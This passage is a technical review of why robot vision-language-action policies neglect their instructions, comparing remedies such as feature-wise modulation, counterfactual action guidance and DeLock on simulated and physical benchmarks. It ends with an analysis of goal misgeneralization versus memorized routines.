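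A general grasp model could make choosing the right object much easier. In the earlier example, a fairly good reading of "plate" (0.8 against 0.2) was too weak to overcome the strong bias toward the bowl in that scene. A grasp model with no knowledge of the usual task might propose both objects equally often. With the same reading of the word, the policy would then select the plate 80% of the time.

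This advantage is weaker after contact, because the movement generator is trained on demonstrations with the usual imbalance. If it never proposes putting the plate on the stove, the likelihood model can't select that action, however accurately it scores actions against the instruction. LangForce doesn't have this hard limit, since its language branch generates the action directly, but it has no outside source of unbiased proposals.

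### Letting the instruction rescale the image features

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* attributes neglect of the instruction to the rule a model uses to fuse its inputs. It notes that models that answer questions about pictures tend to neglect the image, while models that control robots tend to neglect the text. Many of the robot models are built from the question-answering ones, so the training data must matter too.

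One way to change the rule is feature-wise modulation. The network turns the instruction into two lists of numbers, $g$ and $b$, and uses them to rescale and shift every image feature:

$$F'_{ij}=(1+g_j(L))\,F_{ij}+b_j(L)$$

Here $i$ indexes the image patch and $j$ the feature. Suppose one feature responds to red patches and another to blue ones. The word "red" might set $g$ to 1 for the first and −1 for the second, which doubles the response to red and removes the response to blue. Later layers then receive image features that the instruction has already changed, instead of receiving the instruction as a few text tokens among hundreds of image tokens.

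CLIPort multiplies image features by a sentence vector, which is a form of feature-wise modulation. Kim and colleagues added such modulation to OpenVLA-OFT for a physical two-armed robot but left it out for the LIBERO simulation benchmark, so the policy's failures there are not evidence against the method.

Modulation lets the text strongly affect the action, but whether the policy uses the text still depends on training. If the scene identifies the task, the network can keep $g$ and $b$ the same for every instruction without increasing its loss. It can also use them as task labels. Because modulation scales each feature equally across the whole image, "red block, blue bowl" may strengthen both colours on both objects without indicating which colour belongs to which object.

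RDT-1B, a policy for two-armed robots, takes in image and text tokens at alternating layers so that the more numerous image tokens don't drown out the text, according to *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### Protecting the language model from the action loss

Gradient separation is meant to stop an untrained action expert's corrections from damaging the vision-language model. If $h$ stands for the features that the vision-language model passes on, the action expert trains on

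$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}(\mathrm{sg}(h))$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, short for "stop gradient", leaves the features unchanged but blocks corrections from passing through them. The action expert has to learn from the features as they are. The vision-language model either stays fixed or learns from a different loss.

Co-training supplies such a loss, and developers can use it with or without the separation. As Xu and colleagues write it, the combined objective is

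$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[\log\pi(A\mid S,L)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{text+image}}[\log V(L'\mid S,L)]$$

The second term trains the vision-language model $V$ to produce the right text $L'$, for example the answer to a question about a picture. Xu and colleagues object that everyone who fine-tunes the policy must store and train on this extra data, and find a good balance between it and the robot data. In RT-2, co-training on both kinds of data improved success in unfamiliar conditions, mostly for the largest version.

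Preserving language ability doesn't ensure that the action expert uses it. In the *APT* experiments, blocking the corrections barely changed success with unseen objects and lowered it with unseen containers. Chen and colleagues kept π0.5's language model fixed in their standard training, and the resulting policy did no better on changed tasks than the official version.

Lian and colleagues separated the two abilities more directly in a control experiment, where they trained an ordinary model with an extra loss for predicting the instruction from the image. The model still produced fluent sentences, but when asked what a VLA was, it answered "a blue cloth". Its success rate in SimplerEnv was 56.9%, slightly higher than the 55.2% without the extra loss.

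### Counterfactual Action Guidance

The methods so far require training. Fang and colleagues instead adjust the action while the robot is running. Their Counterfactual Action Guidance computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}})$$

With $\omega=0$ the robot ignores the text, and with $\omega=1$ it behaves as usual. Raising $\omega$ above 1 makes the instruction affect the robot's actions more than usual.

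In this example, a robot moves along a line, with the familiar object at 0 cm and the named object at 10 cm. Without text, the policy sends the robot toward 0 cm. The table shows where guidance sends the robot for four responses of the policy to the instruction.

| What the instruction does to the policy | $\omega=1$ | $\omega=1.5$ | $\omega=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls it partway to the named object | 6 cm | 9 cm | 18 cm |
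| Takes it all the way there | 10 cm | 15 cm | 30 cm |
| Has no effect | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Pulls it towards a wrong object | −4 cm | −6 cm | −12 cm |

In the first row, guidance helps until $\omega$ reaches about 1.67, after which the arm overshoots. A policy that already follows the instruction overshoots at any value above 1. A robot that acts on new images every few steps can correct a small overshoot, but a large one can ruin a grasp. The last two rows show the method's main limit: it can only enlarge a response the policy already has.

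Fang and colleagues tested two sources for the action without text. The training-free variant runs the same policy with its instruction removed. The other uses a second network trained without text, which avoids giving a policy a blank input it has never seen. They set $\omega$ to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for the rest. These are the averages on LIBERO-CF:

| Policy | Outcome | No guidance | Training-free | Second network |
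|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | New task | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
| π0.5 | Source task | 60.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| π0 | New task | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| π0 | Source task | 45.0% | 27.6% | 25.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | New task | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Source task | 78.6% | 76.3% | 41.0% |
| X-VLA | New task | 13.8% | 19.5% | 17.1% |
| X-VLA | Source task | 39.3% | 42.6% | 31.1% |

Even in its best result, π0.5 completed the familiar task more often than the one in its instruction. Guidance also reduced completions of familiar tasks far more than it increased completions of the instructed ones. With the second network, OpenVLA-OFT's completions of familiar tasks fell by 37.6 points, while its success on new tasks rose by 1.7 points.

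Some of that fall reflects poorer execution. With training-free guidance, π0 completed the source task much less often, but it still touched that task's object in 59.3% of trials, compared with 63.0% before. The arm was mostly going to the same wrong object and then failing. A drop in familiar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of better instruction-following unless contact with the named object also rises. For π0.5, contact with the named object rose from 30.8% to 46.3% with the second network.

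Image generators that use this kind of guidance are usually built on one network, trained to work with and without text by randomly deleting the text. When Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way, it completed only 3.7% of new tasks in CF-Spatial, down from 24.4%, and did the source task in 86.5% of trials. The theory would predict something like this, because deleting the text in one-task scenes directly trains the policy to choose the task without it.

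### Residual guidance and reworded instructions

Zhan and colleagues use the same formula under the name Residual Affordance Steering, but apply it to scores for possible actions. If the scores are log-probabilities, the steered policy is

$$P_\omega(A)\propto P(A\mid S)\,P(L\mid A,S)^{\omega}$$

so $\omega$ strengthens the language factor in Bayes' rule. In the bowl and plate example, the policy moves the bowl 83% of the time at $\omega=1$ and 70% at 1.5. The plate becomes the likelier choice only above about 2.1, and at 3 the policy picks it 77% of the time. This form moves probability from one object to the other instead of sending the arm past its target. But Zhan and colleagues tested it on π0 and π0.5, which generate actions by flow matching and don't score a list of options, so overshooting remains possible. Raising $\omega$ from 1.5 to 3 lowered π0's ordinary LIBERO success from 90.7%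 to 82.0%, though π0.5 stayed above 96%.

They also trained the policies on many wordings of each instruction, averaging the loss over the rewordings. The theory suggests that this should teach the policy to tolerate new wording but not to choose between tasks. In Goal scenes with five kinds of rewording, this training raised π0's average success from 45.1% to 66.8%, while guidance alone raised it only to 49.3%. π0.5 started at 75.6% and hardly changed with either method.

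Their most striking gain is hard to attribute to language. With blank instructions, π0's success rose from 25.2% to 63.4% after they added guidance. If a blank instruction is the same input as the formula's text-free case, the two predictions are identical and guidance can't change the action. The likely cause is that the guided version was fine-tuned differently and learned to act without text. The scores by suite support this, because success with blank instructions rose from 41.2% to 95.4% on Object but only from 4.6% to 6.8% on Goal, so the policy got better at doing the scene's usual task.

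Zhan and colleagues warn that their method may hesitate when a command is vague, but when they prompted π0 with "do something", it completed the usual task in 62.5% of trials with guidance and 26.3% without it.

In their closest test of new requests, they withheld two Goal tasks from training, then trained π0.5 briefly on demonstrations of them. After ten training steps, π0.5 succeeded in 27% of trials without guidance and 17% with it. After 100 steps, it succeeded in 31% without guidance and 29% with it. With only two tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but guidance gave no visible help until π0.5 had trained on the new tasks for 1,000 steps, when it succeeded in 91% of trials without guidance and 98% with it.

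### Attention recalibration

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy along with ICBench, their benchmark of instructions that contradict the scene. It targets attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever their relevance. At run time, the method has three steps:

1. It looks for tokens with extreme values in a few of the model's internal features and marks them as sinks.
2. It selects the attention heads (the parallel units that distribute attention) that look at the image without concentrating on its sinks.
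3. In those heads, it cuts the attention on text sinks by 40% and shares the freed amount among the other text tokens.

Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the image, 20% to a text sink and 10% to the remaining words. After the adjustment, the sink gets 12% and the words get 18%, while the image still gets 70%. The formula only moves attention within the text, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as a correction for visual dominance. This shift could still help if the sink is a formatting mark and the other tokens are the meaningful words.

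On Goal, averaged over the four kinds of contradiction, the method reduced the rate at which OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task from 96.2% to 64.8%. π0's rate fell from 84.8% to 42.3%, but π0 used a different formulation that compares predictions, so its result doesn't test the attention change. π0.5's rate barely changed, from 93.0% to 90.4%. On Spatial and Object, every policy still completed the original task in at least 76% of trials.

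Success on ordinary instructions hardly changed, so general damage to the policies' movements is unlikely to explain the drops under altered instructions. The policies became more sensitive to the altered words, but they may not have understood them, because ICBench gives credit for any failure, including one caused by confusion. Testing the same method on paraphrases would show whether it also makes the policies fail when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

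### Cost, ordinary success and faithful success

Few of these methods were evaluated on the same test, and only Counterfactual Action Guidance has scores on a broad set of feasible new instructions. The figures below are for π0.5, except those for LangForce.

| Method | Added training | Added cost at run time | Ordinary success | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | A second branch throughout training | None from the second branch | 55.2% → 66.5% (SimplerEnv) | 2 of 30 → 9 of 30 with a block colour withheld from training (physical arm) |
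| Action guidance, training-free | None | 1.6 times the delay | Not covered by LIBERO-CF | 13.2% → 16.8% |
| Action guidance, second network | About 3 hours on eight H100 processors | 1.7 times the delay, 1.9 times the memory | Not covered by LIBERO-CF | 13.2% → 21.7% |
| Residual guidance | Fine-tuning | A second prediction | 95.2% → 96.7% (LIBERO) | 27% → 17% on two tasks, after ten training steps |
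| Attention recalibration | None | No figure given | 97.8% → 96.3% (three LIBERO suites) | Not tested |

The delay for guidance was about 130 milliseconds per sequence of 15 actions, which is short enough for a physical arm. Guidance improved results by at most 8.5 points, close to the 7 points that Equivariant Counterfactual Training added on changed tasks, though the two used different benchmarks.

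Guidance helped least where the instruction had the least effect without it. In CF-Object, OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 2.0% of trials and completed none of the new tasks. Guidance at $\omega=3$ with the second network raised contact to 3.8%, but the policy still completed none. π0.5 touched the named object in 11.4% of trials without guidance, and the same method raised its success from 5.8% to 18.0%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill the policy lacks. It also can't connect a word to an object if the policy has never learned that connection, which would have to come from demonstrations or from the vision-language model's earlier training.

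## Tests on physical robots

Most of the failures described so far come from policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, whose nearly fixed layouts make shortcuts unusually easy to learn. Physical scenes vary more, and some policies for physical robots learn from much broader data. If the simulator or tuning on a few scenes caused the failures, they should mostly disappear under these conditions.

### Twenty demonstrations of one task and one of the others

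Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a Franka arm with two cameras. They used six scenes, each of which allowed three tasks. In each scene, they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of the others, to imitate how datasets often centre on one task. However, in the scene with a Rubik's cube and a basketball, they recorded no demonstrations with those two objects.

The researchers ran ten trials per instruction with the objects in varying positions, and recorded which target the arm went for and whether it completed the task. The table covers the two rarer instructions in each scene, so each row has 20 trials. The last two columns show results with Counterfactual Action Guidance added, using a second network.

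| Options in the scene, familiar one first | Went for the named target | Went for the familiar target | Completed | Named target, with guidance | Completed, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke, Sprite or Fanta can | 19 | 1 | 12 | 20 | 15 |
| Tape, mustard or Pringles | 14 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Middle, left or right cup | 5 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Corn can on the table, plate or bowl | 13 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
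| Cup onto another cup, plate or basket | 17 | 1 | 4 | 19 | 13 |
| Cup, Rubik's cube or basketball | 13 | 4 | 11 | 17 | 15 |
| All | 81 of 120 | 24 of 120 | 46 of 120 | 96 of 120 | 73 of 120 |

The failure also occurred on a physical robot, but much less often than in simulation. π0.5 went for the familiar target in 20% of these trials, whereas it touched the familiar object in 65.6% of the simulated trials on LIBERO-CF. The single demonstrations may have reduced the failure rate, and so may the starting model, which had already been trained on DROID, a large public dataset recorded with the same type of arm.

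The arm went for the familiar target in 24 trials, 15 of them with the three identical cups. It never did so with the corn cans, where all seven errors were confusions between the plate and the bowl. A habit of taking the can on the table can't explain those errors.

Fang and colleagues report that guidance raised grounding by 9.4 percentage points and success by 17.2. Those averages include the familiar instructions, which left little room for improvement. On the rarer instructions, the gains were 12.5 and 22.5 points. The gain in success is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

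Guidance added 27 completed tasks but only 15 correct choices of target, so better targeting explains only part of that gain. The difference is clearest in the scene where the robot had to put a cup on a plate or in a basket. A slight bias towards the usual goal could spoil the placement even when the arm was visibly aiming for the right one, so the instruction's stronger influence on the robot's movements could still explain the rest of the gain.

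A second demonstration helped about as much as guidance did. On four of the rarer instructions (the left and right cups, the plate and the basket), π0.5 completed 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one demonstration per instruction and 22 with two. With guidance, it completed 8, 20 and 30.

The team also tried longer instructions. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, π0.5 kept to that order in 4 of 10 trials when told to reverse it. When told to move only the apple, it moved both in 8 of 10 trials. Guidance reduced this to 3 trials. In simulation, π0.5 also completed the whole task each time Chen and colleagues shortened a two-part instruction.

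### A two-armed robot and performance at chance

Kim and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on ALOHA, a two-armed robot with three cameras. One task was to scoop a named ingredient into a bowl, and the other was to put a named vegetable in a pot. Each task had three possible targets, with the same number of demonstrations for each. The table shows the number of trials in which the robot approached the named target, calculated from the average scores.

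| Policy | Scoop an ingredient | Put a vegetable in the pot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT with feature-wise modulation | 12 of 12 | 19 of 24 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without it | 4 of 12 | 8 of 24 |
| π0 | 12 of 12 | 13 of 24 |
| RDT-1B | 9 of 12 | 14 of 24 |
| Diffusion Policy | 11 of 12 | 9 of 24 |
| ACT | 11 of 12 | 8 of 24 |

Without modulation, which lets the instruction rescale the image features, OpenVLA-OFT's score fell to exactly one in three, the rate expected by chance. Kim and colleagues used each starting layout once for every target, so a policy that ignored the text and always moved the same way from a given layout would score exactly 4 of 12 and 8 of 24. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the policy ignored the text than a chance-level score from so few trials would normally be.

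The simplest version of the theory has trouble explaining this result. The scene did not reveal the target, and the instruction carried about 1.6 bits of information when the policy chose, so training should have rewarded reading it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the policy relied on misleading visual cues, and that the wrist cameras made this easier. As in LIBERO's Goal suite, the text also adds little information in most frames, because the arm's position soon reveals the target.

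The team recorded 300 demonstrations for the pot task because they first thought a larger dataset might improve language following, but found that the extra data wasn't enough.

Modulation does not fully solve the problem either. ACT, a small policy without a vision-language model, also used modulation in these tasks. It approached the right ingredient in 11 of 12 trials but the right vegetable in only 8 of 24.

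OpenVLA-OFT does not always need modulation either. Kim and colleagues trained a version without it on the 50,365 varied demonstrations in BridgeData V2. Over ten trials per task, it scored 90 out of 100 when told to put either a blue or a pink cup on a plate, and 75 when told to lift either cheese or a chili pepper. They attribute the good results to the original OpenVLA, which already followed language well in these tasks. A design that can ignore instructions after training on a single task family can therefore follow them after broad training.

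### What the developer of π0 and π0.5 measured

Physical Intelligence, the company behind both models, has published several language tests of its own. In *π0*, the larger model followed commands significantly better than a smaller version without vision-language pretraining, over ten trials per task. The paper acknowledges that the models differed in both size and pretraining, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

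The company later reported that π0 itself often follows language poorly. In an example from *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), π0 is told to put a spoon in a bin but picks up a piece of trash instead. The policies in this study learned from many more tasks than the tests covered, so narrow fine-tuning can't be the whole cause.

The remedy, knowledge insulation, stops the action expert's corrections from reaching the vision-language model (gradient separation) and co-trains that model on ordinary image and text data. It also trains the model to predict the robot's actions as text-like tokens, so the model still adapts to robot control. This token prediction is important because the robot failed completely at folding shirts when the vision-language model was simply frozen.

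The tests measured language following separately from task completion. In one, a robot cleared a table of 12 objects, following commands about which object to take and where to put it. In another, it put objects in a drawer in a room that was not in its training data. The robot followed language better with the corrections blocked than it did with π0 or with a version that trained on both kinds of action without the block. But when the training included ordinary image and text data, the unblocked version could also follow language well. That data helped most with objects the robot had never handled.

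Driess and colleagues present the follow rates as charts and ran only ten episodes per task for each policy. They also built the winning method and retrained its competitors. Their ranking is useful evidence about training methods, but small differences between policies deserve little weight. For example, their method got 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 got 0.49 ± 0.09 on a set of DROID tasks scored by progress.

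The researchers' own version of OpenVLA-OFT's design left out modulation and still followed language well in the tabletop tests, which is evidence against the idea that modulation is essential. However, this version had the lowest overall performance.

The company tested π0.5 in two unfamiliar kitchens, with commands such as putting scissors in a drawer or a cutting board in a sink (*π0.5*, 2025). The testers placed the named object farther away than the distractors, so a policy that took something nearby would rarely be right. They estimated that a policy unable to interpret the command would choose correctly about 20% of the time. π0.5 chose the right object much more often than π0, and slightly more often than a version of π0 that was also trained on action tokens.

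This kitchen test measures language following better than LIBERO's ordinary test, because the kitchen was new and the score separated choosing an object from placing it, but it still came from the developer. Kim and colleagues' trials are only a partial outside check on π0, because Chelsea Finn, one of the three researchers, also ran early language-following experiments for Driess and colleagues. In those trials, π0 scored perfectly on scooping and reached the right vegetable in just over half of the pot trials.

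### Lock-in after fine-tuning on one instruction

Users often fine-tune a general policy on a few demonstrations of a specific task. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the user then asks for something slightly different. They call the resulting failure "lock-in". In concept lock-in, the policy keeps choosing the object used in the demonstrations, and in spatial lock-in, it keeps going to the location used in them.

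Researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 demonstrations for each of four physical tasks. The tests required no new skills, but the instructions named a different object or place from the one in the demonstrations. When the fine-tuning data contains only one instruction, the loss does nothing to preserve the policy's responses to other instructions.

Their remedy, DeLock, has two parts. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes to the visual encoder:

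$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\lVert\theta_v-\theta_v^{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_v$ stands for the encoder's weights and $\theta_v^{\text{pre}}$ for their values before fine-tuning. While the robot runs, DeLock also applies a form of Counterfactual Action Guidance at every step of flow matching. This pushes the movement away from the prediction for the practised instruction, rather than from the prediction without text.

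The table gives successes in 20 trials with the new instruction. RETAIN is an earlier remedy that averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. π0.5-DROID was trained on the large DROID dataset and was not fine-tuned on these tasks.

| Practised instruction → new instruction | RETAIN | DeLock without the penalty | DeLock without guidance | Full DeLock | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
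| Blue block on green → green on blue | 6 | 7 | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| Bread on the plate → apple or carrot | 3 | 2 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| Right cup in the box → left cup | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Door labelled with a banana → with an apple | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The main comparison does not include ordinary fine-tuning, so the size of lock-in has to be estimated from the closest substitutes, which are both partial remedies. RETAIN succeeded in 12 of 80 trials, and DeLock without the penalty succeeded in 9 of 80.

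Protecting the visual encoder alone preserved most of the policy's response to object names, but it did not help with the left cup or the labelled door until guidance was added. Freezing the encoder completely produced 39 successes across the four tasks, compared with 63 for the penalty.

The gains from guidance are harder to interpret when there are only two targets. Any guidance strong enough to turn the arm away from the cup on the right may send it to the one on the left, whether or not the policy interprets "left" correctly. Across all seven tasks, three of them simulated, there were four in which the policy without guidance never succeeded. Full DeLock succeeded in 51 of 80 trials on those four, while a skilled policy that chose between two targets at random would succeed in about 40. Adding a third cup would make the test stricter. In Fang and colleagues' scene with three cups, their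 own form of guidance raised correct choices only from 5 to 7 out of 20.

DeLock also requires the user to know which instruction to push away from. That is easy if the policy was trained on one instruction, but there is no obvious choice if it was trained on dozens.

### Policies without narrow fine-tuning

π0.5-DROID gives the most direct evidence on general policies, because the people who tested it did not develop it. It placed the named food on the plate in 18 of 20 trials, so its use of object names seems fairly good. RT-2, which also trained on many tasks, did well with unseen objects too.

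π0.5-DROID's 18 successes at stacking the green block on the blue one look like good binding too. But the published score covers only that order. A policy that liked to put green on top would get the same result, so a convincing test would need the reverse order as well.

Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with the cups, and Huang and colleagues describe its behaviour as close to random switching between the two. Some of what looks like spatial lock-in may therefore be an earlier weakness, with fine-tuning directing errors that were once scattered to the practised location. This could also explain why the identical cups were so much harder than the drink cans for the policy that Fang and colleagues fine-tuned from π0.5-DROID.

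Its score of zero on the labelled door is less informative, because the policy may have been unable to open the doors or may have gone to the same door every time. If it could open them and chose one at random, it should have succeeded several times in 20 trials.

Measuring how much fine-tuning weakens instruction following would require testing the same policy on the same instructions before and after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the base π0.5 rather than π0.5-DROID, and Fang and colleagues give no scores for their starting model in these scenes.

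Broad training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Driess and colleagues write that their method's language following is "still far from perfect", and suspect that correlations in the training data lead the model to ignore some instructions.

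## Misgeneralized goal or memorized behaviour

When a robot skilfully carries out a task nobody asked for, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be repeating a behaviour it memorized. The two can look identical on video, but they would lead the robot to act differently if someone moved the object, blocked the way or knocked the object out of the gripper.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

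In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Their definition compares two explanations of a path $\tau$. Either the policy is an "agent" that tries to maximise some reward $R$, or it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule $d$:

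$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight that each reward or rule has before anyone sees the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

Langosco and colleagues add two prerequisites. Training must be varied enough for the policy to learn skills that still work after the change, because otherwise it tends to memorize simple action sequences. There must also be a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later.

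*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a broader definition that doesn't require a reward. A model counts as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. It misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it is capable of doing what its designers intended but its behaviour fits a different goal. The model needn't represent that goal internally.

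The agent-and-device definition doesn't require the model to be capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues include this requirement because a model that can't do what its designers wanted has a capability problem, whatever else it does.

### Imitation instead of reward

Most of the original cases of goal misgeneralization are from reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and receives rewards. The robot policies in this report mostly learned by copying people. A person who puts a bowl on a cabinet has a goal, so a close copy of the movement will look purposeful even if the policy does not represent any outcome.

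Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in supervised learning, which includes behavioural cloning, but Shah and colleagues apply their definition outside reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknown variables that the model had to ask about. When given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question, which agreed with the intended goal in all ten examples.

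Robot demonstrations with only one task per scene leave the same kind of gap.

A few contrasting demonstrations may not be enough, because the loss is an average and rare cases contribute little to it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning. Goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable reward.

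### Why an unchanged scene can't settle the question

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition in a small maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. In this maze, a policy that had memorized the route would take the same path as one heading for the goal's usual place. The formula gives that path a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent.

The two policies can be told apart only when the goal or the start moves. If the goal moves, the misgeneralizing policy still travels reliably to the goal's old location, and the formula again classifies it as an agent. The memorizing policy gets stuck when the start moves, and the probability that it is an agent falls to 6.7%. Under this definition, memorizing a route is therefore a failure of capability rather than a wrong goal.

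Many tests with counterfactual instructions resemble the unchanged maze. OpenVLA-OFT nearly always completes the source task on Object scenes when the instruction names another object, but the layout is the one it trained on. Either a wrong goal or memorized movements would produce this result.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Let $o_t$ be the camera image at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action.

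- **Usual-task goal.** The policy acts to bring about $G(s)$, the outcome that the demonstrations reached in scene $s$, such as a bowl on the cabinet. The instruction plays no part.
- **Stored movement.** The policy uses the instruction, the scene or both to select a behaviour $k$, then plays it back: $a_t=m_k(t)$. Later images have no effect.
- **Adjustable routine.** The policy selects $k$ in the same way but corrects the movement as it goes: $a_t=\rho_k(o_t)$. It has no aim beyond carrying out the selected behaviour.

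| Change | Usual-task goal | Stored movement | Adjustable routine | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual object moves 10 cm | Follows it | Goes to the old spot | Follows it | π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts |
| Usual object trades places with another | Goes to the usual object | Goes to the old spot | Takes the replacement | π0.5 reached for the replacement in 25 of 30 |
| Something blocks the path | Finds another way to the same end | Keeps to its path | Copes only if the demonstrations covered similar situations | A wheeled robot avoided a person but often didn't resume its task |
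| Instruction changes | Does the same task | Does the source task or another known one | Does the source task or another known one | Both, depending on the suite |
| Usual object is gone | Searches or stops | Closes on air at the old spot | Takes something nearby or closes on air | An arm closed on air, or took the soup that stood there |

When the object was shifted by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in all but five rollouts. This is strong evidence against a stored movement, but it doesn't show whether the policy has the goal of completing its usual task or runs a routine that adjusts to the object's position. Chen and colleagues labelled four of the five exceptions as another trained task, although the instruction hadn't changed, so a small change of layout can apparently alter which behaviour the policy selects. GR00T-N1.7 followed far fewer of the shifts, and a stored movement remains a reasonable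 description of its behaviour.

When the soup and another object trade places, a policy whose goal is to put the soup in the basket should go to the soup's new location. π0.5 rarely did, which is evidence against it having its usual task as a goal, if that goal concerns a particular object.

The learned goal might instead be a location. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It kept relying on location until the training mazes placed the cheese across a fairly large region. In LIBERO's Object suite, the targets start in only two small areas, so a policy trained on it might well learn a similar habit.

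But a goal of reaching a fixed place doesn't explain π0.5's behaviour either, because the policy tracked the replacement object when that object had also shifted. The goal would have to be something like "move whatever is near the usual spot". That goal and an adjustable routine would produce the same behaviour in both tests.

**Something blocks the path.** This row is the most useful for separating a goal from a routine, but it has the least evidence. The wheeled robot comes from the experiments by Glossop and colleagues. It steered around the person, which rules out a stored movement. It didn't return to the task afterwards, which fits a routine better than a goal, but it may have lost sight of its target. It was also heading for the instructed target rather than a wrong one. The 381 labelled rollouts vary only the instruction and the object positions, and include no obstacles.

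When the instruction changed on Object, OpenVLA-OFT continued with the source task, which is consistent with all three explanations. On Goal, π0.5 often switched to a different trained task in the same scene, so the simple explanation that the policy's goal is to do the usual task fails here.

The misgeneralized-goal explanation could still hold if the policy pursues the outcome of whichever known task best matches the instruction. This differs from a memorized, adjustable routine only if the policy can reach that outcome in ways the demonstrations didn't show. In five rollouts on Long, the policy combined pieces of several behaviours. This is weak evidence, given the small number of rollouts, that the policy selects segments of movement rather than pursuing one known outcome.

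**The object is gone.** In the demonstration by Zhou and colleagues, the gripper closed on air where the salad dressing bottle usually stood. A policy with the goal of putting the bottle in the basket shouldn't do this if it can detect that the bottle is missing. A policy replaying a stored movement would. An adjustable routine could also produce the empty grasp, since the arm would go to the usual area and find no object to home in on. This is a single demonstration, and the empty grasps on the UR10e don't add to it because they occurred while Grant and colleagues were injecting recorded activations.

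In LIBERO-CF, however, π0.5 completed the new CF-Spatial tasks more than twice as often when Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object. A movement that always ended at the old spot would not have become more accurate when the object there disappeared, so π0.5 must have been using sight to move the arm towards that object.

The evidence so far therefore best fits the explanation that π0.5 follows an adjustable routine, which the words and the layout both help select. For OpenVLA-OFT on Object scenes, the results in the table don't rule out that the policy is pursuing the goal of the usual task.

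### Which failures meet the definitions

An adjustable routine can still count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' broader definition, which considers only behaviour and capability. When the instruction changed the destination on Spatial, π0.5 almost always put the bowl at the original destination, so its behaviour clearly fitted the wrong goal.

The remaining condition is that the policy could have done what the instruction asked. The CF-Spatial trials meet this condition for many tasks, since π0.5 succeeded once one object was removed. Trials with new verbs may not meet it. If π0.5 can't make the new movement, its return to the source task is a capability failure.

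It is less clear how much tuning the capability condition allows, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, π0.5 still failed most trials of two withheld Goal tasks after 100 training steps but did well after 1,000. Whether 1,000 steps is "quick" depends on how long the same tasks would take to learn from scratch, which the experiment didn't measure.

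The agent-and-device definition is stricter, and whether π0.5 meets it is an open question. Applying the formula would require listing plausible rewards and fixed rules for a robot arm and assigning a weight to each. Langosco and colleagues say that useful weights are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable outside small environments.

### Does the word "goal" add anything?

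There is a good case against attributing a misgeneralized goal to π0.5. The adjustable routine already explains most of its behaviour, and anyone can find a goal to fit a coherent movement after watching it. The broader definition makes this easy because it lets "goal" mean little more than the feature a system responds to. For example, Shah and colleagues describe an image classifier that labelled any animal in snow as a wolf as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow.

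Even in CoinRun, it is unclear whether the policy was seeking an outcome. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall. It had learned to move right, which could equally be a habit or a goal.

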